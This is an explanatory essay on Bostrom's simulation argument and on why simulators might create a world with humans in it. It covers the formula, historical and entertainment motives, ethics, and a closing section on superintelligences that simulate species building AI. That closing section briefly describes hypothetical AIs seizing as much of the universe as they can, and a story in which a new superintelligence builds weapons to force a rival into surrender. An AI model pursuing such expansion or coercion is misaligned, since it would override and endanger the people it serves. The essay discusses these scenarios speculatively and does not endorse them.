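# Why simulators might run a world with humans in it, and whether they would intervene

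## What is the simulation argument, and why do the simulators' motives matter to it?

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we live in a computer simulation. If it is true, the Earth, its history and everyone on it are processes in a computer in another world, where its builders live. That world may be base reality, which nobody simulates, or it may itself be simulated. Philosophers have long told similar stories, about Descartes' deceiving demon or a brain kept alive in a vat, mostly to ask whether anyone can know that an external world exists.

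The simulation argument has a different purpose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, starts from the ordinary scientific picture of the world, asks what a civilisation with vastly better computers could do with them, and concludes that at least one of three things is true:

1. Almost all civilisations at our level of development die out before they reach technological maturity.
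2. Almost no technologically mature civilisation runs a significant number of ancestor simulations.
3. We almost certainly live in a computer simulation.

A civilisation reaches technological maturity, which Bostrom calls the posthuman stage, when it has most of the technology that physical law permits. An ancestor simulation recreates the simulators' own history, or a variation on it, in enough detail for the simulated people to be conscious.

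Only the third alternative is the simulation hypothesis, and a person can accept the argument while thinking one of the other two is more likely. But it is inconsistent to expect our descendants to run great numbers of ancestor simulations and also feel sure that we are not in one. Motives matter to the second alternative, which is true if the people who could run such simulations almost never want to, or if something stops those who do.

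### Minds on computers, and what they would cost

The argument needs one assumption from the philosophy of mind, that a computer running the right program would be conscious. Bostrom does not argue for this. He needs only a modest version, that copying the computational processes of a human brain in fine detail, for instance at the level of single synapses, would be enough for consciousness. Anyone who thinks consciousness requires living tissue can reject the argument, because on that view there are no simulated observers to count.

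*Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) raises a less drastic worry. Consciousness might take a lot of computing power and be of no use to the simulators. If so, the simulations that need the least computing power, which would also be the most numerous, would contain people who behave normally and feel nothing. Our own consciousness would then be evidence that we are not in one of those simulations. The paper also allows that consciousness may come automatically with the computation, and nobody knows which possibility is right.

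Bostrom estimates that simulating a human brain would take between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. The low figure is extrapolated from a piece of the retina whose function engineers have replicated, and the high one is based on the number of synapses and how often they fire. Simulating the surroundings adds less than one might expect, because a simulator has to supply only what the people inside would notice. The interior of the Earth can be left blank, distant stars can be crude sketches, and microscopic detail can be filled in when somebody looks through a microscope. Computers are an exception, because people rely on their hidden workings and can check the results, so the simulation may have to track them down to the single logic element. Some critics calculate the computing power needed to simulate a whole universe and conclude that it is impossible. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation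 Argument FAQ*, agrees that it may well be, but replies that the argument never required it.

So most of the computation goes into simulating the brains. The first draft of the argument, *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom, 2001), estimated the entire mental history of humankind at 10^32 to 10^35 operations, by multiplying 100 billion people by 50 years each and by the number of operations a brain performs per second. The draft counts 3 million seconds in a year instead of over 30 million. The 2003 paper raises the range tenfold, to 10^33 to 10^36, but the inputs multiply out to roughly 10^34 to 10^37.

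None of this matters much compared with the 10^42 operations per second that Bostrom cites for a computer with the mass of a large planet. Even at the highest estimate of the computation required, such a machine could simulate all of human mental history in about fifteen millionths of a second. With one millionth of its capacity, it could run about two million complete histories a year. The 10^42 figure is a rough estimate based on designs that no one has built. But even if it were too high by a factor of a million, a mature civilisation with many such machines could run ancestor simulations with a small share of its computing power.

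### The formula

Bostrom combines these quantities into an expression for the share of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations:

**f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)**

- **f_P** is the fraction of human-level civilisations that survive to technological maturity.
- **f_I** is the fraction of mature civilisations that are interested in running ancestor simulations, or that contain at least some individuals with both the interest and the means.
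- **N_I** is the average number of ancestor simulations that an interested civilisation runs.

The product f_P × f_I × N_I is the number of simulated histories for each original history, and the 1 in the denominator represents the original history. Suppose that one civilisation in ten reaches maturity (f_P = 0.1), one mature civilisation in a thousand is interested in running simulations (f_I = 0.001), and each interested civilisation runs a million (N_I = 1,000,000). The product is then 100, so f_sim is 100/101, or about 99%.

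That result assumes that nine in ten civilisations perish and that 999 in 1,000 of the survivors never run simulations. These pessimistic assumptions hardly lower it because, on the estimates of available computing power, N_I can be so large that the product stays high unless another factor is tiny. If f_P is 0.1 and each interested civilisation runs a million simulations, f_I has to fall to one in 100,000 before even half of all people are unsimulated. If each runs a trillion, f_I has to fall to one in 100 billion. Computing power is therefore not a serious constraint, and if a fair number of civilisations survive, the share of people who are simulated depends on whether any of those civilisations want to run simulations.

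The second alternative requires more than general indifference among mature civilisations, since f_I counts a civilisation as interested if a few of its wealthy members are. It therefore amounts to what *The Simulation Argument* (Bostrom, 2009) calls "a strong convergence among technologically mature civilizations". Either practically all their members lose the desire to run ancestor simulations, or practically all of them live under effective laws against doing so.

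Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, thinks such a convergence is likely because a civilisation that cannot rule out being simulated has to fear that creating conscious simulated people will get its own world shut down. He adds that this reason applies to every civilisation in that position, and that those that survive long enough to face the choice have probably learned some caution. This could make f_I small, but it may not make it smaller than one in 100,000. The worked case above already assumes that 99.9% of mature civilisations abstain.

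The formula treats every history as if it held the same number of people, which becomes important later. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, point out that this can make the result badly wrong. Suppose one civilisation has 1,000 people and never matures, while another matures after only 10 people have lived and simulates its own history once. Half of the civilisations mature and each of those runs one simulation, so the formula gives a simulated share of one third. But only 10 of the 1,020 people are simulated, or about 1%.

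Their first repair is to assume that civilisations which never simulate anyone do not have astronomically more people than those which do, allowing for up to a million times as many. If 100 billion people live in each simulating civilisation before it matures, the assumption fails only if the others average more than 100 million billion. To reach that number with 20 billion people alive at a time, a civilisation would have to last some 100 million years without dying out or maturing, so the assumption seems fairly safe.

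### From the share of simulated people to one's own case

To get from this count of people in the universe to a claim about us, Bostrom adds what he calls a bland indifference principle. If a fraction x of all people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and we have no information on whether experiences like ours are more or less likely than others to be simulated, then our credence (our degree of belief) that we are in a simulation should be x. In symbols, Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x.

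Bostrom uses a comparison to defend the principle that our confidence that we are simulated should match the fraction of people who are. Suppose that 60% of people carry a certain sequence in their junk DNA, and that it has no visible effects and isn't correlated with any known trait. Someone who has never had a DNA test should be 60% confident of carrying it. Carriers and non-carriers have different lives and different thoughts, but none of those differences is a clue to who has the sequence. Bostrom also imagines everybody betting on whether they are simulated. If nearly all people are simulated and everyone bets that they are, nearly everyone wins.

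Philosophers have objected to this step more than to the arithmetic. Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, argues that general facts about proportions should not guide a person who has particular information about their own case. Bostrom applies the principle only to people who lack such information, so the dispute is now about whether we have it, for example whether seeing one's own hands counts as information that one has a body of flesh.

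Birch, in *On the Simulation Argument and Selective Skepticism*, criticizes the same part of the argument. He notes that the case for the indifference principle is independent of the case for the three alternatives, and objects that it requires us to doubt selectively, trusting our senses about physics and the future of computing but not about what we are made of.

Bostrom has a reply to a similar complaint. If we are in a simulation, the third alternative is already true. If we are not, our evidence about computers is sound and the argument goes through as before. This reply protects the claim that at least one of the three alternatives holds, but it does less to defend the principle itself. A reader who agrees with Birch can accept every number in the formula and still decline to treat f_sim as a credence.

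Even someone who accepts the principle should be careful about what would count as new evidence. In 2001 Bostrom wrote that if we ever run ancestor simulations ourselves, we will have to conclude that we live in one. In *Simulation expectation*, Thomas rebuilds the argument around what a person's total evidence supports and warns against assuming that discovering many simulations in progress would raise the odds that we are in one. One reason for caution, from Harris, is that some simulators may block simulations inside their own, so our success in running them would be evidence that we are not in one of those simulations.

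### Counting by motive

The term f_I groups together everyone who would run an ancestor simulation, whatever their reason. That is enough for asking whether we are simulated, but to ask what our simulators want, we have to separate them by motive. Some might want to watch history unfold, while others might want to obtain an AI that someone builds inside the simulated world. These groups could treat us very differently.

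A simple extension of Bostrom's formula gives the probability of each motive. A motive's weight is the product of three numbers: the fraction of mature civilisations that act on it, the number of simulations each of them runs for that purpose, and the number of people with experiences like ours in each simulation. If we are simulated, and we apply the indifference principle again, the chance that our world was created for a given motive is that motive's weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

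The numbers in this table are invented, and they show how far the result can stray from a simple poll of civilisations.

| Motive | Mature civilisations that act on it | Simulations each runs | People in each simulation | Simulated people per 1,000 mature civilisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, few runs | 10% | 1,000 | 100 billion | 10^16 |
| Rare, many runs | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 100 billion | 10^17 |
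| Rare, many runs, small worlds | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1 billion | 10^15 |

In the first two rows, a hundred times as many civilisations hold the common motive as the rare one, yet the rare one accounts for ten times as many simulated people. If these were the only two motives, about 91% of simulated people would exist because of the rare one. Asking what a typical advanced civilisation would want is therefore not enough, because a rare motive that requires millions of simulations can account for far more simulated people than a common one that requires only a few.

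In the third row, each world has a hundredth as many people, and the rare motive's share against the common one drops to about 9%. Turchin and colleagues argue that simulations needing little computing power, including those built around a single person, should be the most numerous. That is plausible as a count of simulations, but it takes 100 billion one-person simulations to match the population of one full history. If simulating brains takes most of the computing power, as Bostrom supposes, then dividing the same computing power among many small simulations produces no more people than using it for a few large worlds. On that assumption, a motive's weight depends mostly on how much computing power its holders use to simulate people, however many separate runs they divide it into.

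It also matters which people the simulators choose to simulate. Bostrom and Kulczycki's second repair counts only people who share some specific piece of our evidence about our place in history. They rank people by how close they were born to the creation of the first one-megahertz processor, and ask about the person ranked one-billionth. A history that gets as far as computers contains exactly one such person, no matter how long its Stone Age lasted.

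This has a consequence for weighing motives that they do not draw. A simulator who cares only about the computer age can skip the earlier tens of billions of lives. Simulating the roughly 8 billion people alive today takes about a twelfth of the computation needed for the full 100 billion, so the same amount of computation yields about twelve times as many people in our position. Motives that concern our own period therefore gain weight relative to a general curiosity about the past.

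### How much the argument establishes

In the 2025 FAQ, Bostrom calls the simulation argument "basically sound" and gives the hypothesis that we live in a simulation a "substantial probability", but he has never claimed to show that it is true. He declines to name a figure, partly because it would suggest more precision than he has. He sees no strong evidence for or against any of the three alternatives. He reports that people often tell him it is obvious which one is true but disagree about which, and he considers many of them overconfident. Harris cites estimates of 20% from an earlier paper of Bostrom's and roughly 25% from the philosopher David Chalmers, which are judgements about how to assign probabilities without strong evidence rather than measurements.

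A second limit, that the original argument covers only ancestor simulations, bears directly on motives. The argument is restricted this way because we know something about civilisations that start out like ours, since we belong to one, and can make an informed guess at what their technology will allow. Turchin and colleagues want to drop the restriction. On their version, either we live in a simulation, or civilisations and other processes that create simulations are absent or extremely rare anywhere in the universe. We could then be in a simulation even if humans go extinct or our descendants choose not to run any, because some alien civilisation could run one instead.

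Including alien simulators broadens the argument but removes most of the basis for the original calculation. There is no observed sample of alien simulators, and no way to tell how many would produce anything resembling a human being. Turchin and colleagues rely instead on a general principle that observations requiring fewer resources to generate should outnumber those requiring more. They concede that the comparison may not be well defined in an infinite universe.

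Bostrom grants that simulators might create people quite unlike their own ancestors, and that we could be such people. He thinks the method is less solid in that case, because it is unclear whether the principle of indifference applies to observers who are very different from one another. He also says it is unclear how anyone could estimate how likely our simulators are to resemble us, except perhaps by speculating about why they would create simulations.

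## Why would anyone simulate a world with humans in it?

One way to guess at simulators' motives is to ask why people make simulations now. In *How To Live In A Simulation*, the economist Robin Hanson (2001) looks at the plays, films, role-playing games and computer models of his own time and assumes that our descendants will have roughly similar reasons for making theirs. He grants that the mix of reasons will change in ways nobody can anticipate, and claims only that the method gives a rough guide.

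On this basis he expects some people to simulate history out of academic interest, to learn what happened or what would have happened under other conditions. He expects more simulations, "perhaps the vast majority", to be made for storytelling and entertainment. Some of our descendants might play a part in them, and some might enjoy acting as a moral God who rewards and punishes the inhabitants. Other writers suggest that simulators might also want to bring back the dead.

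People already have most of these interests. *Simulations and Simulacra* (Elliott, 2017) describes historical video games as big business. *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues) discusses AI models that imitate particular individuals, including historical figures and the recently dead. Most people who simulated a world for such reasons would be observing simulators, who want to learn from or enjoy what happens in it. A building simulator, who runs a world to obtain or test an AI that someone makes inside it, would have different requirements.

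### Studying the past

A historian who wants to know what happened in some period has to simulate it, including the people whose actions the records leave out. Nobody has a complete record of the world in, say, the year 1200 to start the simulation from. Even if the simulation started from one, Turchin and colleagues point out, the most detailed physical model could not predict the real course of events, because of quantum uncertainty and complexity. The historian would probably have to run many versions and keep the ones that agree with the surviving documents, ruins and bones. The result would be a range of likely pasts, and nearly everyone simulated to produce it would have lived through a history that never happened.

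Studying how history could have gone differently also takes many simulations. In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, Greene gives the example of the outbreak of the First World War. To find out what caused it, researchers would run a very large number of simulations, vary the conditions at the point where events could have taken another path, and look for trends. Social scientists could use the same technique to tell causes from correlations. The simulators need not be human. In *Innocence Lost*, Dainton (2002) imagines alien historians who have learned about us from our broadcasts and replay the years before our extinction with varied parameters to see how we could have averted it.

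Such a study can start shortly before the point of divergence and stop once the outcome is clear. A run that starts in 1914 needs adults who remember the 1890s, but Turchin and colleagues suggest that simulators could create a set of false memories once and reuse it for many short runs. It is harder to simplify the people safely, because researchers who don't yet know what caused the war also don't know whose decisions affected it.

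### Stories and role-play

A storyteller can choose a dramatic period, give full attention to the main characters and treat everyone else as background. They may also need to run the simulation only once, which counts against Hanson's guess. Greene points out that experiencing the First World War takes one simulation or a handful, while explaining it takes a vast number. Since people today use simulations for both research and entertainment, Greene concludes that we should start by assuming an entertainment simulation is no more likely than a research one.

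However, Greene compares one viewer with one research question. A civilisation may have billions of viewers, and they may not want to share a simulation. This matters most for role-play, where each participant wants to make their own choices. Hanson imagines someone in the future who asks to be a famous film actor at a party at the turn of the millennium. The simulation might last one night and contain only the people in the building and a few others visible from it. Everyone at the party except this person would be simulated.

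Dainton describes a kind of role-play in which we would be people from the future visiting the past. Brain implants, or a drug that lets people steer a dream, might give someone a lifelike day in the past and cover their real memories with false ones, so that they believed they were an ordinary person of the early 21st century. Because a living brain would produce the experience, this could happen even if no computer can ever be conscious.

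He counts these visits in days. Six billion people lived through 2002, which makes just over 2 × 10^12 days of experience. If the technology then lasts for 10,000 generations of 10 billion people, and each person takes a single one-day trip to 2002, that adds 10^14 days, or about 50 for every original one. With a million generations of 100 billion people, the ratio is about 50,000 to one. It is still about 50 to one if only one person in a thousand makes the trip.

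The calculation shows how quickly an occasional pastime adds up, but it depends on everyone choosing the same year. If the travellers in the smaller scenario spread their visits evenly over 5,000 years of history, 2002 would have only about one simulated day for every hundred original ones. Dainton suggests that our time might be popular because his descendants could be curious about what it was like when people first realised that they could be simulated. This is an ingenious reason, but he has no way to estimate how many people would share it.

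Hanson's "vast majority" also refers to the number of simulations, but our chances of being in a given kind depend on how many people those simulations contain and how long they live there. A simulation of the whole world from the start of 1914 to the end of 1918, with about 1.8 billion people, would contain as many days of human experience as some 33 billion simulations of a one-day party with 100 guests. Most simulations could easily be for entertainment even if most simulated life is in those run for research.

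Turchin and colleagues raise another doubt about entertainment: most people's lives are too boring to make a good game. But they suggest that the player may enter our world only rarely, while the rest of us carry on by ourselves. On that view, a dull life is no evidence against entertainment, because a game with a large cast needs many people to whom nothing much happens.

### Judging conduct and bringing back the dead

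Hanson briefly mentions the moral God, a descendant who likes to judge people and might reward or punish the inhabitants of a simulation for how they have lived. Such a descendant could simulate almost any period that offered real moral choices, but would need to follow each person long enough to see what they did. The people judged would need minds, because there would be little point in punishing a character who felt nothing. Hanson gives no reason to think that this taste for judging would be common.

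Turchin and colleagues describe a related but kinder idea, in which simulators move people into another simulation after they die. They distinguish this from resurrection because the people never existed outside a simulation, and the simulators give them an afterlife for purely moral reasons.

In a resurrection simulation, the simulators want to recover people who really lived. A future AI would start from whatever data survived about them, run a full simulation of the world they lived in, and fill the gaps in its knowledge with random noise. Each person would live out their original life and then wake up somewhere better. The AI would have to simulate the actual period and people in enough detail to reproduce the memories and character of everyone it wanted to bring back. The imitations that Hurshman and colleagues discuss would be far easier to produce because they reproduce only aspects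 or signs of a person's psychology.

Dainton reports a proposal by the physicist Frank Tipler that does without the data. If the mind is a computation, and there are only finitely many possible human lives of finite length, then a computer with practically unlimited power could simulate all of them, including the lives of everyone who ever lived. Dainton objects that the scheme depends on "a good many colossal ifs" and that nothing makes such a future particularly likely. The scheme also removes any connection between the simulated people and history, since nearly all the simulated lives would belong to people who never existed.

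Turchin and colleagues think that a resurrection simulation might need to be run only once, which would make such simulations rare compared with those for research that takes thousands of runs. But a benevolent AI might have a reason to repeat it. Other simulators might be running the same lives for experiments, in which the people might suffer. The AI could then run so many copies of its own simulation that most people living any given life would be in one that ends happily. Turchin and colleagues call this measure manipulation, and they admit that it may not be feasible or desirable.

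### A wider list of motives and creators

Turchin and colleagues place these motives in a broader classification that also covers simulators whose interests are nothing like ours. Their figures for the number of runs are rough guesses.

| Purpose | Examples | Number of runs expected |
|---|---|---|
| Work on AI | Confining a first advanced AI in a virtual world; replaying the origin of such AIs | From a few to perhaps trillions, depending on the task |
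| Scientific research | Estimating how often civilisations survive; studying human history; having humans solve scientific problems | Many for the survival question, with no figure for the others |
| Resurrection | Recovering the people of the past | Possibly one |
| Entertainment | Games, stories and private worlds for individuals | Most future simulations, if the present trend continues |
| Measure manipulation | Copying lives so that most people who live them are in a chosen kind of world | No figure, but very many by design |

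They consider scientific, resurrection, entertainment and measure-manipulation simulations the most probable. They doubt that anyone would use simulated humans to solve scientific problems, because an advanced AI would have more effective methods.

Their list of possible creators is just as broad. It includes humans, superintelligences (AIs far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task), aliens, God, people who are themselves simulated, and natural processes that produce minds by chance and so have no motive. They use the word "simulation" loosely enough to include dreamers and novelists as well. They think a superintelligence is the most likely creator, but doubt that we can guess what kind.

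The plausible motives depend on who created the simulation. Aliens have no dead relatives on Earth and no nostalgia for it, though they could be curious about us. A superintelligence might run a simulation to resurrect the dead because its makers wanted that, or it might run one for its own reasons, such as forecasting what rival superintelligences will be like.

In a note to an academic mailing list, *comments on ethical & legal issues of simulation?* (2006), the legal scholar Peter Jenkins names four uses for realistic simulations: reflective nostalgia, historical research, testing new forms of AI, and backing up civilisation in perilous times. Unlike the other human motives, a backup would require preserving the simulators' own present as faithfully as possible. If we lived in one, we would be seeing the simulators' era rather than their distant past.

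### Would advanced beings bother?

Hanson's method works only if the people who can run these simulations still want roughly what we want. In his 2001 draft, Bostrom considered how their wants might change. A civilisation far more intelligent than ours might get no scientific value from ancestor simulations. It might also regard recreation as a very inefficient way to get pleasure compared with directly stimulating the brain's reward centres.

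Very intelligent beings could still have something to learn from studying history. A brilliant historian cannot read a letter that somebody burned in 1340, and may have no better way than a simulation to find out how a billion people would have reacted to a different event. The objection is more convincing if mature civilisations already have all the records they want, or stop caring about creatures like us.

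The argument that people could get pleasure more easily in other ways applies only to those who want nothing else from their entertainment. Dainton brings up the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its user a preprogrammed stream of experiences from any pleasant life they choose. Nozick thought that few of us would plug in permanently, because the machine would live our lives for us. Someone who refuses it for that reason wants to act as well as feel, and might still enjoy a role-playing simulation in which they make their own decisions. Pleasure alone also wouldn't satisfy someone who wants a dead grandmother back.

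Bostrom's main reply is that the second alternative requires the loss of interest to be almost universal. Many people today would run ancestor simulations if they could, so mature societies would have to be very different from ours, with no fairly wealthy, independent people who have human-like desires and are free to act on them. Perhaps they are, but that is a much stronger claim than saying most advanced beings would have better things to do.

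White (2015), in *Simulation, self-extinction, and philosophy in the service of human civilization*, goes further and argues that civilisations like ours may need simulation to survive. They face threats of self-destruction from states and from individuals, and White thinks they probably need large, psychologically realistic social simulations to get past those threats and stay safe afterwards. If he is right, most civilisations that reach maturity will have learned to simulate people, and few would lack interest in doing so.

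But a society trying to avoid a war next year needs to simulate its own citizens before it has the enormous computers of a mature civilisation. Its early, coarse models might help it survive without containing anyone conscious. White's argument supports the creation of worlds like ours only if mature civilisations go on to study earlier crises by simulating people in full detail.

### Would ethics or law stop them?

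The moral case against ancestor simulations is that they would create people who suffer. Bostrom replies that we do not usually think it was wrong for the human race to exist, and tend to value its existence highly. Dainton adds that most people are glad to be alive, and asks whether it might be wrong not to create simulated people who would feel the same way.

Dainton considers two other moral objections. One is that a simulated life has less intrinsic value than a real one, so nobody should impose it on others. He thinks this is weak because even a life of lesser value can be worth living. He also sees no reason to rank simulated people below us if they make their own choices and share their world with others who do the same.

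Dainton takes deception more seriously. Whoever runs an ancestor simulation misleads billions of people for thousands of years of their time, and a historian can't tell them the truth without spoiling the history. Dainton allows that this might persuade future simulators not to run such simulations. But the objection doesn't apply to a person who chooses a two-day holiday in a simulation of the Napoleonic Wars and agrees to forget that it is a holiday. Moral scruples might therefore end simulations of whole civilisations without ending simulated holidays.

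Bostrom points out that a moral consensus would not be enough, because a civilisation would also need a way to stop members who disagree. Dainton doubts that a ban would succeed. The public and powerful companies would oppose it, and most people would not take the simulation argument seriously until they had tried the technology, by which time billions of simulations would exist. The ban would also have to last indefinitely. One generation might outlaw simulations so that people could trust that their own lives were real, but it could never be sure that later generations would keep the law. In *Historical Simulations*, Jenkins (2006) likewise expects a future society to be motivated to create many historical simulations and to overcome the ethical and legal obstacles.

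Dainton's reasons are persuasive for a society with elections, consumers and changing governments, but less so for a civilisation in which a single authority controls all the large computers and can keep to a rule for millions of years. If mature civilisations generally end up under such an authority, a ban could work, though each authority would also have to want one.

Turchin and colleagues argue that if benevolent AIs refuse to simulate suffering humans, then any simulator we have is probably indifferent to suffering, or worse. They suggest that such refusals might lower the chance that we are simulated from 99.999% to 99.9%. That would mean 99% of simulations disappear, but the rest still outnumber reality by about a thousand to one. These figures are only illustrative, and the conclusion about our simulators assumes that benevolent simulators would not run a world like ours. Bostrom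 and Dainton give reasons to doubt this. Turchin and colleagues also allow that a kind simulator could run a painful history but switch off people's experience whenever the pain became intense, leaving them with faint false memories of it.

### Would a cheaper model do?

Even a simulator who is very interested in human history may not need to create any humans. A researcher studying the causes of a war might need only a statistical model, which predicts how populations behave without simulating anyone's mind. Economists and epidemiologists often work this way. If mature civilisations did the same, they could study all of history without creating any conscious people, and their interest in it would not make it more likely that we are in a simulation.

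Greene answers that simulated people will behave like real people only if the processes that govern them nearly match those of a human mind. If minds can run on computers, we should then expect these simulated people to be conscious. The argument is most convincing for questions about how history could have gone differently. A statistical model draws its patterns from what people have done, and there are no records of a 1914 in which Archduke Franz Ferdinand survived.

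Greene's claim is less convincing when a simulator needs only totals or a passable likeness. The AI models that Hurshman and colleagues discuss can reproduce some of a person's values and style of communication without copying the person's brain. These models fall far short of matching everything someone would do over a lifetime, but they show that a good deal of human-like behaviour doesn't require the very accurate imitation that Greene's claim is about.

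Simulated people might also behave accurately without being conscious. Bostrom assumes that a computer would be conscious if it copied a brain's processing, but he deliberately does not extend this to every program that acts like a human in all situations. A mature civilisation might produce the same behaviour some other way, and then we could not infer from his assumption whether its simulated people felt anything.

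The objection therefore matters more for some motives than for others. An audience may be content with convincing actors who have no inner life, and so may a scholar, if the predictions are right. But someone who wants to bring back the dead, or to judge and reward people, needs those people to be conscious. If good substitutes exist, resurrection and judgement could account for a much larger share of conscious simulated people than the popularity of those motives would suggest.

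### Worlds in which only some people have full minds

Simulators can also compute some people in full and use substitutes for the rest. Hanson compares this to how engineers model a vibrating aeroplane wing, using more detail where the wing bends most. The right amount of detail at any point depends on how much computation it takes and how much an error there would distort the result. In his party simulation, if the visitor walks out into the city, the simulators might erase the other guests and create people for the street instead. They could base the behaviour of people far from the visitor on statistics or recordings from earlier runs. People in a crowd might only wiggle about and mumble "peas and carrots", as film extras supposedly once did.

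Dainton calls a simulation communal if several people with minds of their own share it, and individual if it has only one such person and everyone else is part of the environment. Turchin and colleagues describe a case in between. In a simulation designed to study global catastrophes, the only fully conscious people might be the thousand or so who work on preventing them. Limiting a simulation in this way could greatly reduce the computing power it needs. The researchers estimate that simulating every atom in the observable universe in real time could take more than 10^80 operations per second, compared with 10^15 to 10^20 for a single human mind.

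Greene's point about behaviour limits how far a simulator can go in this direction. A stranger on a train can follow a script, but a husband or wife has to respond sensibly to a fully conscious partner for forty years, in situations nobody planned. If that takes nearly as much computation as a real mind, a simulator who wants one convincing life also has to supply something close to real minds for the family, friends and colleagues. The simulator would save computation mostly on people whom the main character never gets to know.

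Simulators would choose which people to give full minds according to their motive. A historian of the First World War would need full minds for at least the politicians and generals, and for anyone else who might have changed their decisions. A storyteller could give them to only the main characters and those close to them. Simulators who wanted to resurrect the dead would have to include everyone they hoped to recover. People in one of these worlds who know they are conscious can conclude that they have full minds, but they have no such direct evidence about strangers.

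## Why would a superintelligence simulate people about to build AI?

A superintelligence that cared nothing for humans or their history could still have a practical reason to simulate them. It may have to share the universe with other superintelligences. If biological species build most of those, watching simulated species build AI is one way to learn what they will be like.

In *Our Reality*, James Miller and Alexey Turchin (2025) argue that this is probably why our world exists. Miller is an economist, and Turchin was the lead author of *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*. They call the simulator a paperclip maximizer, after the stock example of a superintelligence that turns everything within reach into paperclips because its makers failed to give it a better goal. They use the name for any AI that takes over as much of the universe as it can for some arbitrary purpose, though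 they don't think the purpose would actually be paperclips.

Such an AI would be an observing simulator, one that wants information about the AIs that humans build but has no use for the AIs themselves.

### Why rivals' values matter

In *The Hour I First Believed*, a half-serious essay for April Fools' Day, Scott Alexander (2018) begins his argument by imagining two expanding superintelligences that are going to meet. Humans built one, which wants paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy built the other, which wants thumbtacks. If they fight, either could be wiped out, both have to spend resources on weapons, and the winner may be too weak to resist a third party. The loser might also do something desperate, such as destroying the universe.

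If both AIs can predict who would win, they have little reason to fight. They could divide the territory or agree to what Alexander calls a values handshake. Suppose both put the paperclip AI's chance of winning at 60%. Each then rewrites itself as a new AI that values paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. The merged AI can use each resource for whichever product it suits best, and outsiders face a single opponent.

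Even a much weaker party may have something to bargain with. In a short story by Yvain (2011), a newly created superintelligence works out that an older one probably exists and would destroy it. It considers building weapons that could do immense damage to the older one, in the hope of negotiating a conditional surrender.

A superintelligence that knows what its rivals are likely to want can plan for these encounters. According to Miller and Turchin, it can decide how much to devote to military capacity, and it may be able to avoid conflicts and begin trading before the parties meet. Trade without contact is called acausal trade. Each party predicts how the other would respond to an offer, and does its share only if it predicts that the other will do the same.

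### From rivals to simulated humans

A superintelligence could want almost anything, so a list of possible goals would do little to predict which are most common among its rivals. Those goals depend on who built the rivals and what went wrong. Miller and Turchin argue that evolved minds vary far less than possible superintelligences, so it makes sense to simulate the evolved minds first and see what they build. This seems plausible, because a species has to survive, reproduce and cooperate well enough to invent computers, while an AI can have a goal that would have killed off any animal.

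The simulator would therefore sample many species, including humans. Turchin and colleagues had already suggested that Earth may never have existed outside a simulation, and that a non-human intelligence may be trying out different starting conditions for evolution.

The superintelligence would simulate some species more often than others. Miller and Turchin expect more runs for civilisations that arise early in the universe's history, because their AIs have longer to spread and the superintelligence is more likely to meet them. They also expect more runs for reckless species than for wise ones. They think there are fewer kinds of aligned AI (AI that pursues what its makers want or value) than of unaligned AI, so a small sample would be enough for a species that builds only aligned AI.

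The simulation has to include the people building the AI because their decisions help determine its goals. Those goals could depend on which company or government builds it first, how much its leaders worry about safety, and what its engineers overlook. People with no influence on these decisions matter much less to the simulation, and Miller and Turchin accept that many apparent people in it may not be conscious. Whether the simulator needs any conscious people depends on whether a model that takes less computation could predict the outcome well enough without them.

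Most of human history matters to this simulator only because it leads up to those decisions. Turchin and colleagues thought it reasonable to simulate about 150 years from the start of the 20th century, since most of the critical choices fall in that period.

A commenter on Miller and Turchin's post uses poker to show how a simulator could save more work. To evaluate a poker program, a tester could have it play 100 million hands. Or the tester could take 100,000 opening deals, have the program play each one 100 times, and then have it play the 10,000 deals with the most variable results another 1,000 times each. The second method takes only 20 million hands, and half of them go to the deals with the most variable results. A simulator could likewise rerun the moments when a small change might lead to a different AI, and rarely rerun periods that turn out much the same every time.

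Miller and Turchin think the simulator might stop before it has to run the new superintelligence, and infer from the humans' work how it would behave. They give three reasons:

- The new AI might find a way to harm the simulator's world.
- Simulating humans is cheaper.
- Real superintelligences that resemble the new one might regard the simulation as a hostile act.

But stopping early loses information. Another commenter compares it to studying human psychology by examining the single-celled organisms from which humans evolved, because a superintelligence would go on changing long after the simulation had stopped. Turchin and colleagues had already pointed out in 2019 that a run misses the most interesting data if it ends before the AI starts improving itself, but requires enormous computing power if it continues. A simulator that stops early therefore needs a good theory of how a finished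 design develops into a mature superintelligence, and Miller and Turchin don't explain where it would get one.

### Earlier versions of the idea

In his talk *Why Now?*, the entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn (2012) suggested that superintelligences might simulate each other in order to talk. He argued that they would probably want to find one another, but that light seems very slow to a fast-thinking mind, signals cannot reach the most distant regions, and travel wastes energy. Each could instead simulate the other and interact with the copy. If the copies were accurate, the result might be indistinguishable from a real conversation.

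The superintelligence would simulate many possible partners and choose the worthwhile ones. Tallinn proposed a tree search, so that the simulator computes a shared past only once. The simulator runs one history until that history produces a superintelligence, goes back one step and computes a slightly different ending, then goes back two steps, and so on. The number of simulated moments rises exponentially as the histories approach their end. If every history splits in two once a decade, for example, about half of all the simulated decades are final ones.

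Tallinn's simulator has to run the finished superintelligences because it wants to talk to them. That makes it a building simulator, and an AI produced in one of its runs would have a very different future from an AI that the simulator never switches on.

Alexander's essay is more about bargaining. He suggests that superintelligences would estimate which other superintelligences are likely to exist, even in universes they can never reach, and work out what negotiating with them would lead to. Some might simulate different combinations of values in different situations to see which superintelligences would make good bargaining partners. He says he still needs to think this part through.

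Turchin and colleagues came closest to the 2025 proposal with two kinds of simulation from their list of purposes. In a Fermi simulation, an alien intelligence that cannot see any other civilisations simulates possible ones to estimate how common civilisations are. The name comes from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens. In a singularity simulation, an AI replays the creation of the first superintelligence under varied conditions, perhaps to identify partners for acausal trade or to learn what proportion of superintelligences are malevolent. Turchin and colleagues see no practical difference between the two when the simulator is an alien AI, which would also want to know how attempts to build AI turn out on other planets.

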